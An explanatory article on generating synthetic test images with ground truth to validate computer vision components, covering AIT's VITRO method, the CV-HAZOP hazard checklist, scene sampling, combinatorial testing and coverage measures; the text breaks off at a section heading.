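# Generating synthetic test images with ground truth to test computer vision components

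## What generated test images are and why they are made

A computer vision component is software that takes camera images and returns information about the scene, such as the outline of each pedestrian or the distance to a wall. Engineers test it by giving it images for which they already know the correct answer. Usually these are photographs that people have labelled by hand, but a program can also generate test images. It builds a virtual scene from a written description, renders the image that a camera would record there, and computes the correct answer from the same description.

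In 2016, in *An Experience Report on Requirements-Driven Model-Based Synthetic Vision Testing*, Murschitz, Zendel and colleagues at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology in Vienna tested an early prototype of an aircraft detector for a small propeller plane. The detector uses a single camera to watch for other aircraft on a possible collision course. The institute calls its method for generating test images VITRO, short for "vision testing for robustness". One of the tests begins with a scene description: a dome with a picture of the sky, roughly flat ground, and an Airbus A340 whose starting point, direction and speed bring it head-on towards the camera. A rendering program turns the description into an image. Because the program records which object each pixel came from, it also writes out a mask of the same size that labels every pixel as sky, ground or flying object.

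The mask is the ground truth, the correct output for that image. A test case consists of an image and its ground truth, or a sequence of images, each with its own mask. The detector receives only the image and returns the regions it has marked as aircraft. *Testing Robustness of Computer Vision Systems* (Murschitz, 2018) depicts the next step as a subtraction, where the error is the difference between the component's output and the expected output. If no marked region overlaps the Airbus, the detector has missed it, and a marked region over empty sky is a false alarm. Because the image and mask are generated, the test doesn't require flying an Airbus towards a light aircraft or tracing the Airbus's outline by hand.

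### What such a test is for

Software engineers distinguish verification from validation, and generated images mostly serve validation. Verification checks that the code implements its specification correctly. Validation checks that the algorithm does the job it was meant for, including under difficult conditions. For example, a detector may contain a filter that removes small specks as noise. The filter passes verification if it removes specks exactly as specified, but the detector fails validation if the filter also removes a distant glider. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) notes that general software methods are good enough for verifying vision code. Validation, however, needs test data made for vision.

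Validation also differs from benchmarking, although both compare outputs with ground truth. A benchmark runs many algorithms on one fixed dataset to rank them. Middlebury and KITTI are public benchmarks for stereo vision, the estimation of distance from two cameras. Even a fair ranking can reveal little about how algorithms handle glare or half-hidden obstacles if the dataset contains few examples of either. Zendel and colleagues write that people in the field often see algorithms with high benchmark scores do poorly in real use, though they present this as common experience, not a measurement. Someone validating a component looks for cases that might make it fail. The score on a test set with many hard cases therefore doesn't estimate how often the component will fail in service, where such cases are rarer.

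The word "robustness" causes confusion because vision researchers and safety engineers use it differently. In vision, it usually has the statistical meaning that an estimate stays close to the truth even when some of the data are bad. A standard technique is RANSAC (random sample consensus), which fits a model to many small random samples of the data and keeps the fit that is consistent with most of the data. In safety engineering, a robust system is one that handles abnormal situations and abnormal input safely. A method can be robust in the statistical sense and still produce an answer when mud covers the lens, where the safe response would be to report that the camera is blocked. Zendel and colleagues object that the statistical techniques do not assess how a system responds to highly unexpected data.

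Testing robustness in the safety sense requires negative test cases, which are inputs outside the component's specification for which the right response is to report failure. Murschitz lists a blocked sensor, mixed-up colour channels and images of something unrelated. Zendel (2023), in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, points out that under ordinary scoring, guessing on a difficult image can only raise the score compared with reporting failure, so a test set without negative cases favours components that always guess.

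### Why generate the images

A greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels has 307,200 pixels, each with one of 256 values, which gives 256^307,200 possible inputs, or roughly 10^739,811. Almost all of them are noise that no camera would record, but the rest are still far too many to test exhaustively. Testers of ordinary software usually divide the inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the program should treat alike, and test one member of each. They cannot divide images this way because nobody can define mathematically the set of all pixel arrays that show a tree.

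A generator avoids this difficulty because its users define the classes in terms of the scene (which type of aircraft, from what angle, against what sky) and the program then computes the pixels. With 10 to the power 739,811 possible images, somebody has to choose which ones to test, and a generator gives much finer control over that choice than photography does. The number by itself doesn't favour rendering, though, since a thousand rendered images are as tiny a fraction of it as a thousand photographs are.

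To label a photograph, someone has to draw its mask or at least correct it, and getting every pixel right takes so long that most projects don't try. Nikolenko (2019), in *Synthetic Data for Deep Learning*, shows examples from Microsoft's widely used COCO dataset in which the mask of a dog or a person is a rough polygon. He guesses that correcting the whole dataset by hand would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The ground truth can also vary with the person who labels the image, and AIT's poster *VITRO* gives edge detection as an example.

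Some tasks are close to impossible to label by hand. Optical flow is the apparent motion of every pixel from one frame to the next, and a person cannot judge it pixel by pixel. Sensors don't help much either, because according to Nikolenko, commodity optical flow sensors run the same estimation algorithms that one would want to test. This is why low-level vision tasks such as optical flow are one of the oldest uses of synthetic images. Researchers were evaluating optical flow algorithms on them in the late 1980s, well before anyone needed large datasets to train neural networks.

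Generated images can also cover situations that nobody can stage. A collision-avoidance camera matters most in the seconds before a collision, which a test pilot cannot safely recreate. Murschitz and colleagues describe searching real data for specific situations as time-consuming and often infeasible, and even where the material exists, finding it can mean sifting through gigabytes of mostly unlabelled video. Newer work on self-driving vehicles addresses the same problem. The European research programme ITEA lists a project that aims to generate large synthetic datasets of rare traffic situations, because developers struggle to capture enough of them on the road.

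The last reason is coverage, the share of a stated list or range that a test set exercises. Coverage cannbe calculated for a collection of photographs, because nobody wrote down what the collection was supposed to contain. Such collections are also lopsided in ways that their makers do not notice, as Torralba and Efros demonstrated in 2011 by training classifiers to recognise which dataset a picture came from. For the aircraft detector, by contrast, Murschitz and colleagues fixed the limits in advance: altitudes from 200 to 2,000 metres, speeds from 100 to 200 km/h, daylight, no rain, and at most three flying objects of six possible types. Within those limits, one can calculate what the test cases cover and what they leave out.

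AIT's publications sometimes overstate this point. The poster *VITRO* states that testing on real images lacks computable coverage measures, but coverage of a written list of problems can be computed for photographs if someone annotates them. The same group later did this by hand for Middlebury and KITTI, counting which of the listed problems appeared. Coverage of a continuous quantity, such as the angle of approach, is much harder to recover from photographs. In both cases, coverage is measured only against the list or limits that somebody wrote down. The aircraft study's limits exclude rain, so full coverage of them would provide no evidence about a flight through rain.

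Before any images can be generated, someone must model the aircraft, the skies and the cities. Nikolenko concedes that 3D modelling is still mostly manual labour, though he counts it as a one-time effort. That effort is probably worthwhile when thousands of images come out of the same models. For a few hundred pictures of something easy to photograph, hand labelling may well take less work. A component may also behave differently on a rendered image than on a real one. Exact labels don't rule this out, because even a badly modelled scene gets exact labels.

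### Three ways to make a test image

Rendering can produce several kinds of ground truth along with each image. *UnrealCV* (2016) presents a tool that connects vision software to the Unreal game engine, and describes a virtual living room in which a script places the camera at random positions, at the eye level of a person or a robot vacuum cleaner. The script can also change the lighting, the materials and the position of objects. With each image it saves the distance to every visible surface, the direction each surface faces and a mask for each object. This ground truth is exact for the virtual scene because the program computes it from that scene.

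A tester can also degrade an existing image, real or rendered, by adding noise, blur or artificial fog. The original image's ground truth, including any errors, still applies as long as the change doesn't move or hide anything the labels describe.

Neural networks can also generate test images. *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing* (2021) uses a network to turn a segmentation mask, an image that assigns each pixel to a category such as road or pedestrian, into a realistic-looking image. The mask serves as the intended ground truth, but the network may not draw a pedestrian everywhere the mask marks one. The researchers therefore first check that the component under test behaves on the generated images as it does on the corresponding real ones, and only then generate images from a simulator's masks.

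### VITRO

Oliver Zendel, Wolfgang Herzner and Markus Murschitz presented the method in *VITRO* at a robotics symposium in October 2013. They promised test data with measurable coverage of the typical and critical optical situations that a given application will meet. They were concerned with robots that work near people, and development had begun in R3-COP, a European project on cooperating robots. Other project partners contributed parts of the method. *Overview of Simulation of Video-Camera Effects for Robotic Systems in R3-COP*, by Kučiš, Zemčík and colleagues, describes software from Brno University of Technology that imitates lens effects, exposure adaptation and camera motion to make rendered images look more like a physical camera's output.

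The process starts with a domain model, a formal description of the objects, lights, media, cameras and constraints in one application. Engineers add visual hazards, which are scene elements, relations or imaging effects that tend to degrade a vision algorithm's output, such as shadows, reflections or one object hiding another. They pick the relevant hazards from CV-HAZOP, a checklist that AIT compiled with a risk analysis method from the chemical industry. The quantities left open by the domain model, such as object positions, form a parameter space. The software chooses points spread evenly through this space, and each point defines one scene. Many scenes would look nearly the same, so the software groups them by properties such as the visible fraction of an object and keeps a representative of each group. It renders these scenes and computes their ground truth. Engineers then run the component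 under test on the images and compare its output with the ground truth to find its errors.

Zendel, Herzner and Murschitz illustrated the result in the magazine *ERCIM News* with a home robot that had to locate a certain box. They varied the distance and orientation of the box and plotted each test case as a dot. The dot's colour showed the algorithm's confidence in its answer, and its size showed how far off the answer was. The algorithm never reported high confidence when its error was large. But the robot found the box in only a few orientations, a weakness that a handful of photographs of an upright box would have hidden. The researchers also recommend using the method during development, starting with simple scenes and moving to harder ones once the component can handle the simple ones.

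In a later European project, EMC2, AIT applied VITRO to an early version of a Spanish inspection system that measures the shape of manufactured parts in free fall. The test parts varied in shape, position, material and texture. According to *VITRO*, reflections and materials did not affect measurement quality, but complicated shapes reduced it. The aircraft study followed the same approach.

It is unclear how much of this AIT still maintains, though the checklist is better documented than the image generator. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger committed to maintaining the checklist on the VITRO website and moderating changes from outside contributors. In 2023 Zendel reported that it had 1,470 entries and was freely available online. *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (June 2023) extended the analysis to laser distance sensors and released the results publicly. As for the image generator,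 Murschitz still showed synthetic weather and tramway scenes in December 2018, but by then much of the group's effort had moved to WildDash, a test set of real driving scenes collected from public internet sources and chosen for the hazards they contain.

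## Defining the situations and choosing which to test

Testers first write down the component's task and its domain, the part of the world where it has to do that task, because a generator can only build scenes that somebody has described. At AIT, Murschitz and colleagues had testers and developers agree on both, using standards, functional descriptions, the component's requirements and known problems. The group also chose the type of ground truth and listed the questions they wanted to answer, such as how the background affects the number of false detections.

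One invented example is a pedestrian detector for a car. Its task is to draw a box around every pedestrian between 5 and 65 metres ahead. Its domain is city streets in dry daylight, with the sun between 0 and 60 degrees above the horizon. Two engineers could agree on this description and still picture different streets, and a program could not generate a scene from it.

### The domain model

The domain model expresses the description in a form that a program can check. Murschitz and colleagues build theirs from two kinds of rule. Rules of existence specify which classes of object may appear, alone or together, and which parameters describe each one. For the pedestrian detector, the classes might be pedestrians, parked cars, buildings, the sun and the camera. A pedestrian's parameters would include distance from the camera, height, walking direction and clothing colour. Every parameter has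 either a range or a list of permitted values. Relation rules restrict how parameters combine, which prevents the generator from producing pedestrians embedded in walls. For example, a pedestrian's feet must touch the ground, a parked car must stand parallel to the kerb, and no two objects may fill the same space.

A scenario adds constraints that narrow the model to one kind of situation. For example, "a child steps out from behind a parked car" fixes where the child starts but leaves open the car's colour, the child's speed and the sun's position. In the aircraft study, each scenario was a flight manoeuvre, such as overtaking. A list of scenarios is fully covered once each scenario has one test case, so full coverage can be a weak result when each scenario has many free parameters.

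Much of a domain model consists of artwork and data. An early AIT poster on the EMC2 project's website lists object shapes, textures, light sources and media alongside the constraints. AIT used common computer graphics formats for the objects and devised its own XML notation for the relations between them. A generator with adjustable parameters produces variants of similar objects, such as cups, so nobody has to model each one by hand.

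Engineers of self-driving vehicles and aircraft use the term operational design domain (ODD) for the conditions under which a system is designed to work. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) cites two international standards for road vehicles, ISO 34503 (2023) on vocabulary for describing an ODD and ISO 34505 (2025) on evaluating scenarios and generating test cases. An established vocabulary helps testers notice what they have left out. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) uses a six-layer model to look for gaps in existing driving datasets. The layers are the road, roadside structures, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, the weather and digital information. The paper also observes that trucks and trams carry their sensors higher than cars do, and that perception software trained on car images may transfer poorly to that viewpoint. The domain model should therefore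 include the camera's mounting height.

A real domain statement can be short. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) defines one for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. Six parameters with fixed ranges describe a cone of possible approach positions. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible, the aircraft must be inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, and the flight must take place in clear daylight. The images come from LARD, a public dataset that takes most of its runway views from Google Earth.

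Even a domain defined this neatly can be wrong. Bougacha et al. (2026) concede in *LARD 2.0* that their sampling of the earlier cone produced unrealistic landings, which made it hard to judge how a model would perform in operation. They tightened the cone, divided it into segments and extended the domain to airports with several runways. Testers should compare a domain's limits with real operation before they measure how well the tests cover it.

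### Why the world has to be closed

Coverage can't be calculated until the model specifies everything that counts toward the total. Murschitz and colleagues therefore treat the domain as a closed world, in which anything missing from the model does not exist. They admit that a closed description may leave out situations that occur outdoors, but argue that it at least makes the limits of the test data known. Zendel makes the stronger claim that test data can never completely match the open world in which autonomous systems operate.

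Testers have to compare the model with something outside it to find out what it lacks. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two coverage measures for automated vehicles, both by de Gelder and colleagues. The first measures how much of the operating domain a set of recorded driving scenarios covers, and the second measures how much of the recorded driving fits into the catalogue of scenario categories. If the generated tests include every category in the catalogue but a tenth of the recorded driving fits none of them, the tests cover 100% of the catalogue and still leave that tenth untested.

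Software testers also use "coverage" for the share of a program's code that tests execute. In *Testing Computer Vision Applications*, Nica, Wotawa and colleagues measured this for image-processing libraries from the Austrian institute Joanneum Research. The tests exercised about 88% of the decision outcomes in the segmentation library but under 15% in the convolution filter library. Code coverage can identify untested code, but it doesn't measure whether the test images include situations such as a low sun, because much the same code runs on images of bright and dark streets.

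### Drawing scenes that obey the rules

Many points in the parameter space describe scenes that break a relation rule. The software has to avoid those points and still spread the tests widely. In the version of VITRO that Murschitz and colleagues published in 2016, the procedure has five steps:

1. Engineers encode the domain model as a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) problem. An SMT solver takes a set of logical and arithmetical statements and looks for values that make all of them true, or shows that no such values exist.
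2. The software draws a candidate point from a low-discrepancy sequence, which fills the space evenly.
3. It checks the candidate against the SMT model.
4. If the candidate breaks a rule, the software draws the next one. After a certain number of failures, it has the solver generate a valid scene instead. If the solver cannot find one either, the rules contradict each other for the requested scenario.
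5. The accepted values become a test case. They fix the starting positions and everything needed to simulate the scene over time, and the renderer then produces images and labels for chosen moments, for example 100 frames at 20 frames per second.

A solver could generate valid scenes without any sampling, but solvers return whichever solution they reach first, and successive solutions are often nearly identical. VITRO uses the sequence to spread out the scenes and the solver to ensure that they follow the rules.

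Discrepancy is a measure of how unevenly a set of points fills a space. To calculate it, scale every parameter to run from 0 to 1 and consider every possible box B with sides parallel to the axes. For N points,

D = the largest value, over all boxes B, of | (number of points in B) / N − volume of B |

A box that takes up half the space should contain about half the points. If it contains none, D is at least 0.5. In general, if a box of volume V is empty, D is at least V, so a low D keeps the untested regions small. Murschitz and colleagues describe this as their aim for a given number of test cases.

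The Halton sequence is a standard way of getting low discrepancy. The nth value of a parameter is n written in some base, with its digits reversed and placed after the point. In base 2, the number 4 is 100, which becomes 0.001, or 1/8. Each parameter uses a different prime number as its base.

For the pedestrian detector, let base 2 set the distance between 5 and 65 m and base 3 set the sun's elevation between 0 and 60 degrees. Suppose that, because of glare, the specification does not require detection beyond 45 m when the sun is below 10 degrees. The domain model then contains a constraint that excludes these scenes.

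| Point | Base 2 | Distance | Base 3 | Sun elevation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 35 m | 1/3 | 20° | accepted |
| 2 | 1/4 | 20 m | 2/3 | 40° | accepted |
| 3 | 3/4 | 50 m | 1/9 | 6.7° | rejected |
| 4 | 1/8 | 12.5 m | 4/9 | 26.7° | accepted |
| 5 | 5/8 | 42.5 m | 7/9 | 46.7° | accepted |

Point 3 has the pedestrian 50 m away and the sun at 6.7 degrees, so it fails the check and the software moves to the next point. The box with the pedestrian beyond 20 m and the sun above 20 degrees makes up half the space but contains none of the first four points, so their discrepancy is at least 0.5. Point 5 is the first to fall inside this box.

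The software rejects a scene with a distant pedestrian in glare in the same way as one with a pedestrian embedded in a wall, but the glare scene could easily occur on a real road. Testers can discard the wall scene, but they should keep the glare scene as a negative test case to check whether the detector reports that visibility is too poor.

The glare constraint excludes only one-eighteenth of the space, so rejections are rare, but they become a problem when there are many rules. Ten independent rules that each reject half of the candidates would accept only one in 1,024, and a rule that requires an exact value, such as a car exactly parallel to the kerb, would reject practically all of them. Scenic, a language for describing simulator scenes, also discards samples that break a rule and can have the same problem. VITRO then uses its solver, but the solver's scenes may not be evenly spread,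 so testers should record how many test cases came from it. Building the rule into the parameters is often better, for instance by calculating the car's direction from the kerb instead of choosing it at random.

Low-discrepancy sequences also work less well when there are many parameters. With ten parameters, a plain Halton sequence uses the first ten primes, the last two of which are 23 and 29. In the first 22 points, the ninth and tenth parameters have the values n/23 and n/29, so they rise together and none of these tests combines a high value of one with a low value of the other. Scrambling the digits reduces this effect, but a tester should still plot pairs of parameters before trusting the spread.

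A patent application by Nair et al. (2009), *Characterizing Vision Systems*, proposed drawing test conditions from a low-discrepancy sequence before VITRO did, though the inventors applied these conditions to an existing image by image processing.

### Grids, random scenes and pairs

The alternative to Halton sampling is a full grid, which tests every combination of a few values per parameter. With ten parameters at five values each, a grid has 5^10, or 9,765,625, scenes, which would take 113 days to render at one second per image. It would also include only five different distances, whereas a thousand Halton points would include a thousand. Grids make sense for two or three parameters, where the results give a complete and readable map of where the component fails.

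Random sampling is simple. If testers draw scenes at random from the distribution that the component will meet in service, they can use ordinary statistics to estimate its failure rate in such scenes, with a margin of error. Methods that space samples evenly lack this advantage. But random points form clumps and leave gaps, and rare combinations may never come up.

Combinatorial testing gives up on testing every combination of all parameters and instead guarantees every combination of any two, or any three. Testers call the two-parameter version pairwise testing. Take three parameters with two values each:

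| Test | Rain | Sun | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | high | light |
| 2 | no | low | dark |
| 3 | yes | high | dark |
| 4 | yes | low | light |

The three parameters form three pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, which makes twelve combinations in all. Each test covers three of them, so at least four tests are needed, and the four in the table cover all twelve. Testing every possible scene would take eight tests. The four scenes missing from the table include rain with a low sun and dark clothing, so a detector that fails only when all three occur together would pass every test.

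The savings grow quickly with the number of parameters. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at Bosch, 2020) models a child crossing a road at an intersection. The model has ten dimensions, such as time of day, fog, street condition and the contrast between pedestrian and background, and 11,520 possible states. A constraint that wet or icy streets always show reflections reduces these to 9,216. The open-source tool PICT covered all 321 permitted pairs of values with 21 tests, and all three-way combinations with 73. The group also imitated unplanned data collection by drawing random sets of tests, 100 of each size. Sets of 21 tests missed about 28.5 pairs on average, sets of 50 missed about 3.2, and sets of 100 usually covered every pair.

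For a much larger model of roads and lanes, with 1.8 × 10^12 states, 420 tests were enough for pairwise coverage. The researchers then added road friction as a parameter with four values. A set generated from scratch still had only 420 tests. When they kept the old tests, all of which had normal friction, PICT added 63 more. Extending an existing set is useful because testers keep discovering new hazards and don't want to start again each time.

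Gladisch and colleagues also measured the coverage of existing photographs. They recorded only which object classes appear in each image, as a substitute for a proper scene description. The training images of Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, covered 89.8% of the pairs, and the validation images covered 82.9%. No validation image contained a tunnel. Some other gaps matter less because a few labels, such as the one for the recording car, have the same value in every image. A larger dataset of 10,557 images covered 96.4%. These figures measure coverage of a model, and Gladisch and colleagues do not report how many failures the resulting tests would find in a detector.

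Pairwise tests can miss failures that occur only when three or more conditions coincide. *Autonomous Systems*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, cites research in which all or nearly all failures involved at most six factors. It also describes a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that involved four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. Pairwise tests could easily miss that combination. In the Bosch intersection model, covering all four-way combinations takes 210 tests and covering all six-way combinations takes 1,224, which is still manageable for rendered images. But much of the evidence on how many factors cause a failure comes from conventional software, so whether few factors are involved needs to be checked for a neural network. *TestifAI* (2026) treats this as an assumption of the method.

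The guarantee also depends on how the testers divide the domain into parameters, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for tests that alter images and questions together. Suppose the domain has three types of precipitation at four intensities, and twelve distance bands. If the testers merge type and intensity into one parameter with twelve values, pairwise coverage requires all 144 combinations of precipitation and distance. If they keep them separate, 48 tests are enough, but heavy snow may never appear with a distant pedestrian. Both test sets have 100% pairwise coverage, so that figure means little without the list of parameters.

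Combinatorial testing suits parameters with a short list of values, such as clothing or street condition. Continuous parameters such as distance or sun elevation must first be divided into bands, and the method doesn't specify the exact value within each band. Low-discrepancy sampling suits continuous parameters but doesn't guarantee any particular combination of categories. Most vision domains contain both kinds of parameter, so it makes sense to choose the categories with a covering set and the numbers with a low-discrepancy sequence. *Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) follows a similar order for an autonomous bus, expanding the discrete parameters by tree search and then sampling the continuous ones.

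All of these methods choose scenes without looking at the component's output. Search-based testing uses the output of earlier tests to look for scenes that cause failures. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) uses an optimiser to adjust rendered car interiors in this way. A search can find failures quickly, but it concentrates on regions where it has already found them, so the number of tests is a poor measure of how much of the domain they cover. In a 2023 comparison on automated driving systems that NIST quotes, Klück and colleagues found every type of fault with three-way combinatorial tests, whereas search-based and random testing did not do so in every experiment. It seems best to run tests spread evenly over the domain first, then search around the failures they reveal.

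### Removing near-duplicates

Points far apart in the parameter space can produce almost the same picture. If a truck hides all but a pedestrian's shoes, changing the colour of the pedestrian's coat has no visible effect. Rendering a hundred such scenes wastes time and distorts the score. Zendel notes that repeated content acts as a hidden weighting. If 60 of 100 images show a pedestrian almost completely hidden by a truck, the overall score will mostly reflect that situation.

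Comparing images pixel by pixel to find duplicates can easily give unwanted results, according to AIT's early poster. A slightly brighter sky changes thousands of pixels without affecting the detector's task, while a distant child stepping into the road changes only a few dozen. Zendel and colleagues therefore group candidates by properties of the scene. For the pedestrian detector, these might be the visible fraction of the pedestrian, the pedestrian's height in pixels and the contrast with the background. The numbers form a vector, and candidates whose vectors lie close together go into the same group. Because the software can calculate these properties from the scene description, it only has to render the representatives. The poster also shows a second set of measures taken from rendered images.

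The result depends on which properties the testers list and how they scale them. If they leave out the direction of the light, a pedestrian lit from behind and one lit from the front may end up in the same group, and one of them will be dropped from the test. A learned component can also give different outputs for two scenes that people consider equivalent, so it helps to keep a few complete groups and check whether the component treats their members alike. Removing test cases can also break a guarantee of combinatorial coverage, so the testers should recalculate coverage afterwards.

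### How much of the domain the tests cover

Aviation regulators have made coverage of the operating domain a practical question. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects the test data for a learned component to cover the whole ODD, but does not prescribe how to demonstrate this. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a method. They merge related parameters where this hides nothing important, work out how the remaining ones depend on each other, remove the combinations that are impossible or not safety-critical, and divide each parameter into bins. Then

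coverage = (permitted combinations of bins that contain at least one test) / (all permitted combinations of bins)

They accept only a coverage of 1. Anything less produces a list of empty combinations, which the testers turn into new scenarios.

For the pedestrian detector, bins of 10 m and 10 degrees make 36 combinations, and the glare constraint removes two. The four accepted points in the earlier table fall into four different combinations, so coverage is 4 out of 34, or about 12%. With bins of 20 m and 30 degrees, there are six combinations, all at least partly permitted, and the same four tests cover 67%. Stefani and colleagues therefore make the bin size depend on how critical each parameter is.

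Stefani and colleagues tried the method on a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, using 1.97 million rows of simulated data. The system's inputs are numbers, such as relative altitude and time to closest approach, not images. Shortly before the closest approach, only small differences in altitude can still lead to a conflict, so the method drops the large ones. Constraints like this reduced the space by roughly 60%. A camera's domain has many more parameters, and the method doesn't currently cover purely categorical ones, such as type of vehicle. Stefani and colleagues stress that full coverage is necessary for correct behaviour but doesn't guarantee it, since a test can land in the right bin without triggering the fault there. This is especially true of neural networks, whose behaviour can vary within a bin.

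Other researchers include the output in the coverage measure. In *AI Test Modeling for Computer Vision System*, Gao and Agarwal (2025) draw up classification trees for the context, the input and the output, and join them in a decision table. Full coverage requires a test for every entry in the table, and each tree also has its own criteria. They applied the model to Seek, an app that identifies plants and animals from photographs, and varied the blur, brightness, distance and colour of the images. The table makes it easy to break down the results by condition. However, the outputs in the Seek study are "pass" and "fail", so an app that never failed could not reach full coverage, however many tests it received.

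The results also call for caution. The overall pass rate of 38% is exactly the average for the four kinds of organism, so it seems to leave out the tests with chairs, bottles and other objects, all of which Seek passed. Gao and Agarwal report a pass rate of 71% for colour images and 8% for greyscale ones, but write elsewhere that greyscale did better.

EASA also asks for representativeness, meaning that the test data follow the distribution specified for the domain. This is a different aim from filling the space evenly. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) measure representativeness for one parameter at a time with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is the sum over all bins of P × log(P/Q), where P is the share of cases that should fall into a bin and Q is the share that does. A value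 of zero means a perfect match, and they suggest treating anything below 0.15 as good or better.

That threshold is fairly lenient. Suppose the sun is below 10 degrees for 5% of the time the pedestrian detector is in use, but in a sixth of the test scenes. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.05 × log(0.05/0.167) + 0.95 × log(0.95/0.833), or about 0.06. This counts as good, although low-sun scenes are more than three times as common in the test as on the road. The extra low-sun scenes help find failures, but testers who also want a failure rate have to correct for them, either by weighting the results or by drawing a second, random set of scenes from the expected distribution.

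## Listing what can go wrong between the scene and the algorithm

The CV-HAZOP checklist is AIT's attempt to find visual hazards by a fixed procedure, so that tests depend less on what a particular tester remembers. Testers of a pedestrian detector include low-sun scenes because anyone who has used a camera knows about glare, but few would think of a lens that projects the outline of its aperture into the picture, or of dirt on only one of two cameras.

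The procedure is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which the chemical industry developed for its plants. Engineers divide a plant into parts and describe each part by parameters, such as the flow through a pipe. They combine every parameter with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "reverse", and ask what each combination could mean. "No flow" might mean a blocked pipe. Zendel and colleagues also considered the standard methods of failure mode and effects analysis, which starts from the ways each component can fail, and fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works back to its causes. They chose HAZOP because engineers can apply it to a system they know little about, and because the guide words prompt ideas.

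### The model and the guide words

AIT's model describes how information travels from the scene to the algorithm. Light sources send light through a medium, such as air or fog. The light strikes objects, sometimes several in turn, and part of it reaches the observer, here the camera. The camera turns the light into digital data, from which the algorithm extracts information. Anything that destroys or distorts information along the way is a hazard, and the analysts assign it to the place where it first arises. For example, if a lamp is so bright that it saturates the sensor, they assign the hazard to the lamp.

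The analysts divided this chain into seven locations. They treated the camera's optics and electronics as separate locations, and did the same for single objects and the interactions between several objects. They then described the seven locations with 52 parameters. The parameters for the medium, for example, are transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties such as polarisation, and particles.

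The 17 guide words include the seven that every HAZOP uses: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse and other than. AIT added five for space, such as "close/remote" and "spatial periodic", and five for time, such as "faster/slower". Combining 52 parameters with 17 guide words gives 884 combinations. Several people worked through each location separately and then compared their results. The whole process took a year. Some combinations made no sense and others had several meanings, so the analysts ended up with 947 meaningful entries, each with a number that testers can cite. The table gives a shortened example for each location, taken from the 2017 journal version of the study, which Zendel reprints in his dissertation.

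| No. | Location | Parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | Light sources | Intensity | More | Light is stronger than expected | Lit objects are overexposed |
| 271 | Medium | Particles | Faster | Particles move faster than expected | Blurred particles obscure the scene |
| 445 | Object | Texture | No | Object has no texture | Stereo algorithm finds no reliable matches |
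| 584 | Objects | Positions | Spatial periodic | Similar objects form a regular pattern | Algorithm confuses them with each other |
| 1059 | Camera optics | Aperture | Where else | Lenses reflect the aperture's outline into the image | Algorithm takes the ghost image for an object |
| 1123 | Camera electronics | Exposure | Less | Exposure is shorter than expected | Dark areas lose detail |
| 1350 | Algorithm | Models | Part of | The algorithm's models are incomplete | Algorithm makes wrong detections |

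### From an entry to a test case

Entry 125 combines "more" with the intensity of a light source. This is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which light, which object or how much more. AIT's narrower version for stereo vision requires a directly lit object that is overexposed. For the invented pedestrian detector, testers might write: "A pedestrian in a pale coat stands in front of a white wall, and direct sunlight overexposes both."

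They can build this scene from the domain model by fixing the coat, the wall and the sun's direction and varying only the strength of the light. Suppose the camera records a brightness of 1 or more as 255, the highest pixel value. In the shade, the wall has a brightness of 0.6 and the coat 0.48. The exposure stays the same throughout because a dark street fills most of the image.

| Light, compared with shade | Wall | Coat | Difference |
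|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 153 | 122 | 31 |
| 1.5× | 230 | 184 | 46 |
| 2× | 255 | 245 | 10 |
| 2.5× | 255 | 255 | 0 |

More light first makes the coat easier to see and then makes it disappear. The correct box around the pedestrian is the same in all four images, since nothing has moved. If the detector finds the pedestrian in the first two images but not in the fourth, the light must be the cause. Zendel and his co-authors recommend this kind of series, in which a hazard increases step by step until the algorithm fails. Such a series is hard to photograph because the sun, the pedestrian and the camera would have to stay still while the light changed.

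The pedestrian's face, shoes and shadow may still be visible in the fourth image. If they aren't, the specification has to state whether the detector should report that it cannot see properly. If it should, the image is a negative test case.

### Narrowing the list and calculating coverage

Testers don't need all 947 entries for any one task. Zendel and colleagues narrowed the list for stereo vision. They specified an algorithm that receives greyscale images from two perfectly synchronised cameras and uses no earlier frames, which excludes many timing hazards. The algorithm has to work in rooms and on roads, including in rain, snow and fog. Six vision experts went through the list and ruled out 552 entries. They could not decide on another 106 by looking at existing test images, which left 289.

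The experts reworded about a fifth of the 289 hazards on the stereo list to make them more specific. They then looked for at least one example of each hazard in three public datasets: two editions of Middlebury, which shows indoor still lifes, and KITTI, which shows road scenes. Each dataset's coverage of the list is the fraction of the 289 hazards they found in it.

| Dataset | Image pairs | Pairs with a marked hazard | Hazards found | Coverage of the 289 hazards |
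|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 19 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 17 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 62 | 76 | 26% |

KITTI has eight times as many image pairs as Middlebury 2014 but only a third more hazards, so adding similar images covers few new hazards. Most of the hazards in the three datasets involve overexposure, underexposure, lack of texture or occlusion. They lack many effects of the medium, the sensor and several light sources acting together. An algorithm could therefore do well on all three without having been tested in fog.

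The percentages use a lenient criterion, because a single example is enough for a hazard to count as covered. They also exclude the 106 undecided entries. If all of those were relevant and absent from KITTI, its coverage would fall to 19%.

### Whether the listed hazards cause errors

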